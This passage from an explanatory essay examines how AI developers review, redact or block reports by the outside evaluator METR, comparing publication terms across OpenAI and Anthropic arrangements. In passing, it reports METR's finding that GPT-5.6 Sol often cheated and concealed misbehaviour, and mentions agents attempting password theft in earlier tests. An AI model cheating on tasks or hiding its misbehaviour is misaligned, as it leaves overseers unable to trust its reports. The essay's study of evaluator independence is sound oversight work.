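The policy also limits what METR's staff can say informally. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, but METR asks them not to say, outside official communications, that no company is close to being able to do a particular task. These are METR's rules from 2026, and ARC's in 2023 may have been different.

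### Why a developer might need to review a report

METR defends letting developers review its reports. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on, and that it is very reasonable for developers to check a report for trade secrets the evaluator included by accident.

Review can also protect the public. A complete record of an agent stealing someone's password could show a criminal how to do it. Kinniment and colleagues could publish their transcripts at little risk because most of the attempts failed, but transcripts from a more capable agent would need more careful review.

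A developer may also share more if it can check what the evaluator will publish. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. This helped METR judge whether its measurements were far too low.

Whether the public benefits from this exchange depends on how often the developer blocks a report. In another invented example, 40 of 200 models are dangerous. A weak test misses 20 of them, while a strong test, with more help from the developers, misses 2. All harmless models pass both tests.

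| Arrangement | Dangerous models found | Dangers published | Chance that a model with no published danger is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, every danger published | 20 | 20 | 20/180, or 11% |
| Strong test, developers block half | 38 | 19 | 21/181, or 12% |
| Strong test, every danger published | 38 | 38 | 2/162, or 1.2% |

If developers block half of the unfavourable reports, the public is no better off with the strong test than with the weak one. The developers still benefit, because they learn of 38 dangerous models instead of 20 and can try to fix them. The strong test is much more useful to the public when developers cannot block its conclusions.

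### Redaction instead of approval

A developer can protect its secrets with a narrower power, the right to redact particular facts from a report. It doesn't need control over a statement that a model can copy itself, because that doesn't reveal how the company built the model. To correct mistakes, the developer needs only a chance to read a draft and reply.

METR has shown that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable conclusion without revealing all the evidence. In May 2026, it published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic gave it non-public material. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, but METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published both its original review and an updated version, with an appendix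 explaining the differences.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, on harm by AI agents inside the companies that build them, also separated evidence from conclusions. According to the excerpt in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies could then approve the non-public evidence.

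Redaction works less well when the facts to be kept secret are also the evidence of danger. In November 2026, after analysing about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing employees, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this progress. He quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

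Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

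His second reason is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because publication could itself cause harm. But it also gives Anthropic grounds to remove the most important evidence. Outsiders can't judge whether the removed passages amount to a roadmap, so someone other than METR would have to read the full version to check.

METR suggested something similar in a June 2025 post about what AI companies should disclose. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the post's options included sharing information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also acknowledged that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks.

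The November report was heavily redacted but still much more useful than a blocked one. METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, shortly before the company's planned stock market debut and less than two months after its chief executive had called for slower progress. Anthropic would have had strong commercial reasons to block the conclusion if it could.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

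OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR disclosed this condition in a note on independence, but readers had not known about it in the case of GPT-4.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the material missing from the GPT-5 report included the exact wording of the assurance checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

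The missing extracts still matter because METR relied partly on GPT-5's reasoning, and readers could have checked METR's interpretation against longer extracts.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review would check for confidential information and trade secrets, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change that it considered problematic.

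The report supports this account, since it still includes METR's findings that the model often cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI's communications staff are unlikely to have welcomed those findings.

But OpenAI had more legal power over publication than it used. METR could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information that was public by then. METR concedes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

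This limit affected METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because METR based that conclusion partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion. It had no reason to, since the conclusion was favourable. The informal understanding would face a much harder test if, a week before a model's launch, METR found that the model was too dangerous to release.

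### What Anthropic promised and agreed to

METR released its report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. METR calls the evaluation independent in its list of posts and marks it as a partnership in its list of reports, but neither list gives review terms. METR also called its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation independent, and OpenAI had to approve that report, so the word does not rule out that Anthropic had to approve this one.

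Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on much better terms. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei said they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, the evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company followed its own safety practices, including while training a model.

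Altman replied that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* includes no publication terms in its account of his reply. Evaluators with that access may still need permission to publish their findings.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had negotiated for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to the story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

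On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and safety practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

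Most outside evaluators do not have these rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Some details in that field are too dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could remove them without controlling SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader publication rights after the review.

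| Evaluation | Can the evaluator publish without approval? | Can it publish conclusions that depend on confidential evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and GPT-4 | No | No |
| METR and GPT-5.6 Sol | Only parts that depend on public information | Only if OpenAI does not block them |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | No | Only with approval |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers | Yes, subject to redactions | Yes, subject to redactions |

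None of the reported terms for the later evaluations mention confidential warnings to a government. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents in September 2026, but public testimony is poorly suited to facts that are too sensitive to publish.

Anthropic can also keep a fact out of a report by never showing it to METR. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, December 2026) argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. METR says its report will describe the limits of its access, but it may not know enough about a document it never saw to ask for it. It can dispute a redaction because it has read the missing passage.
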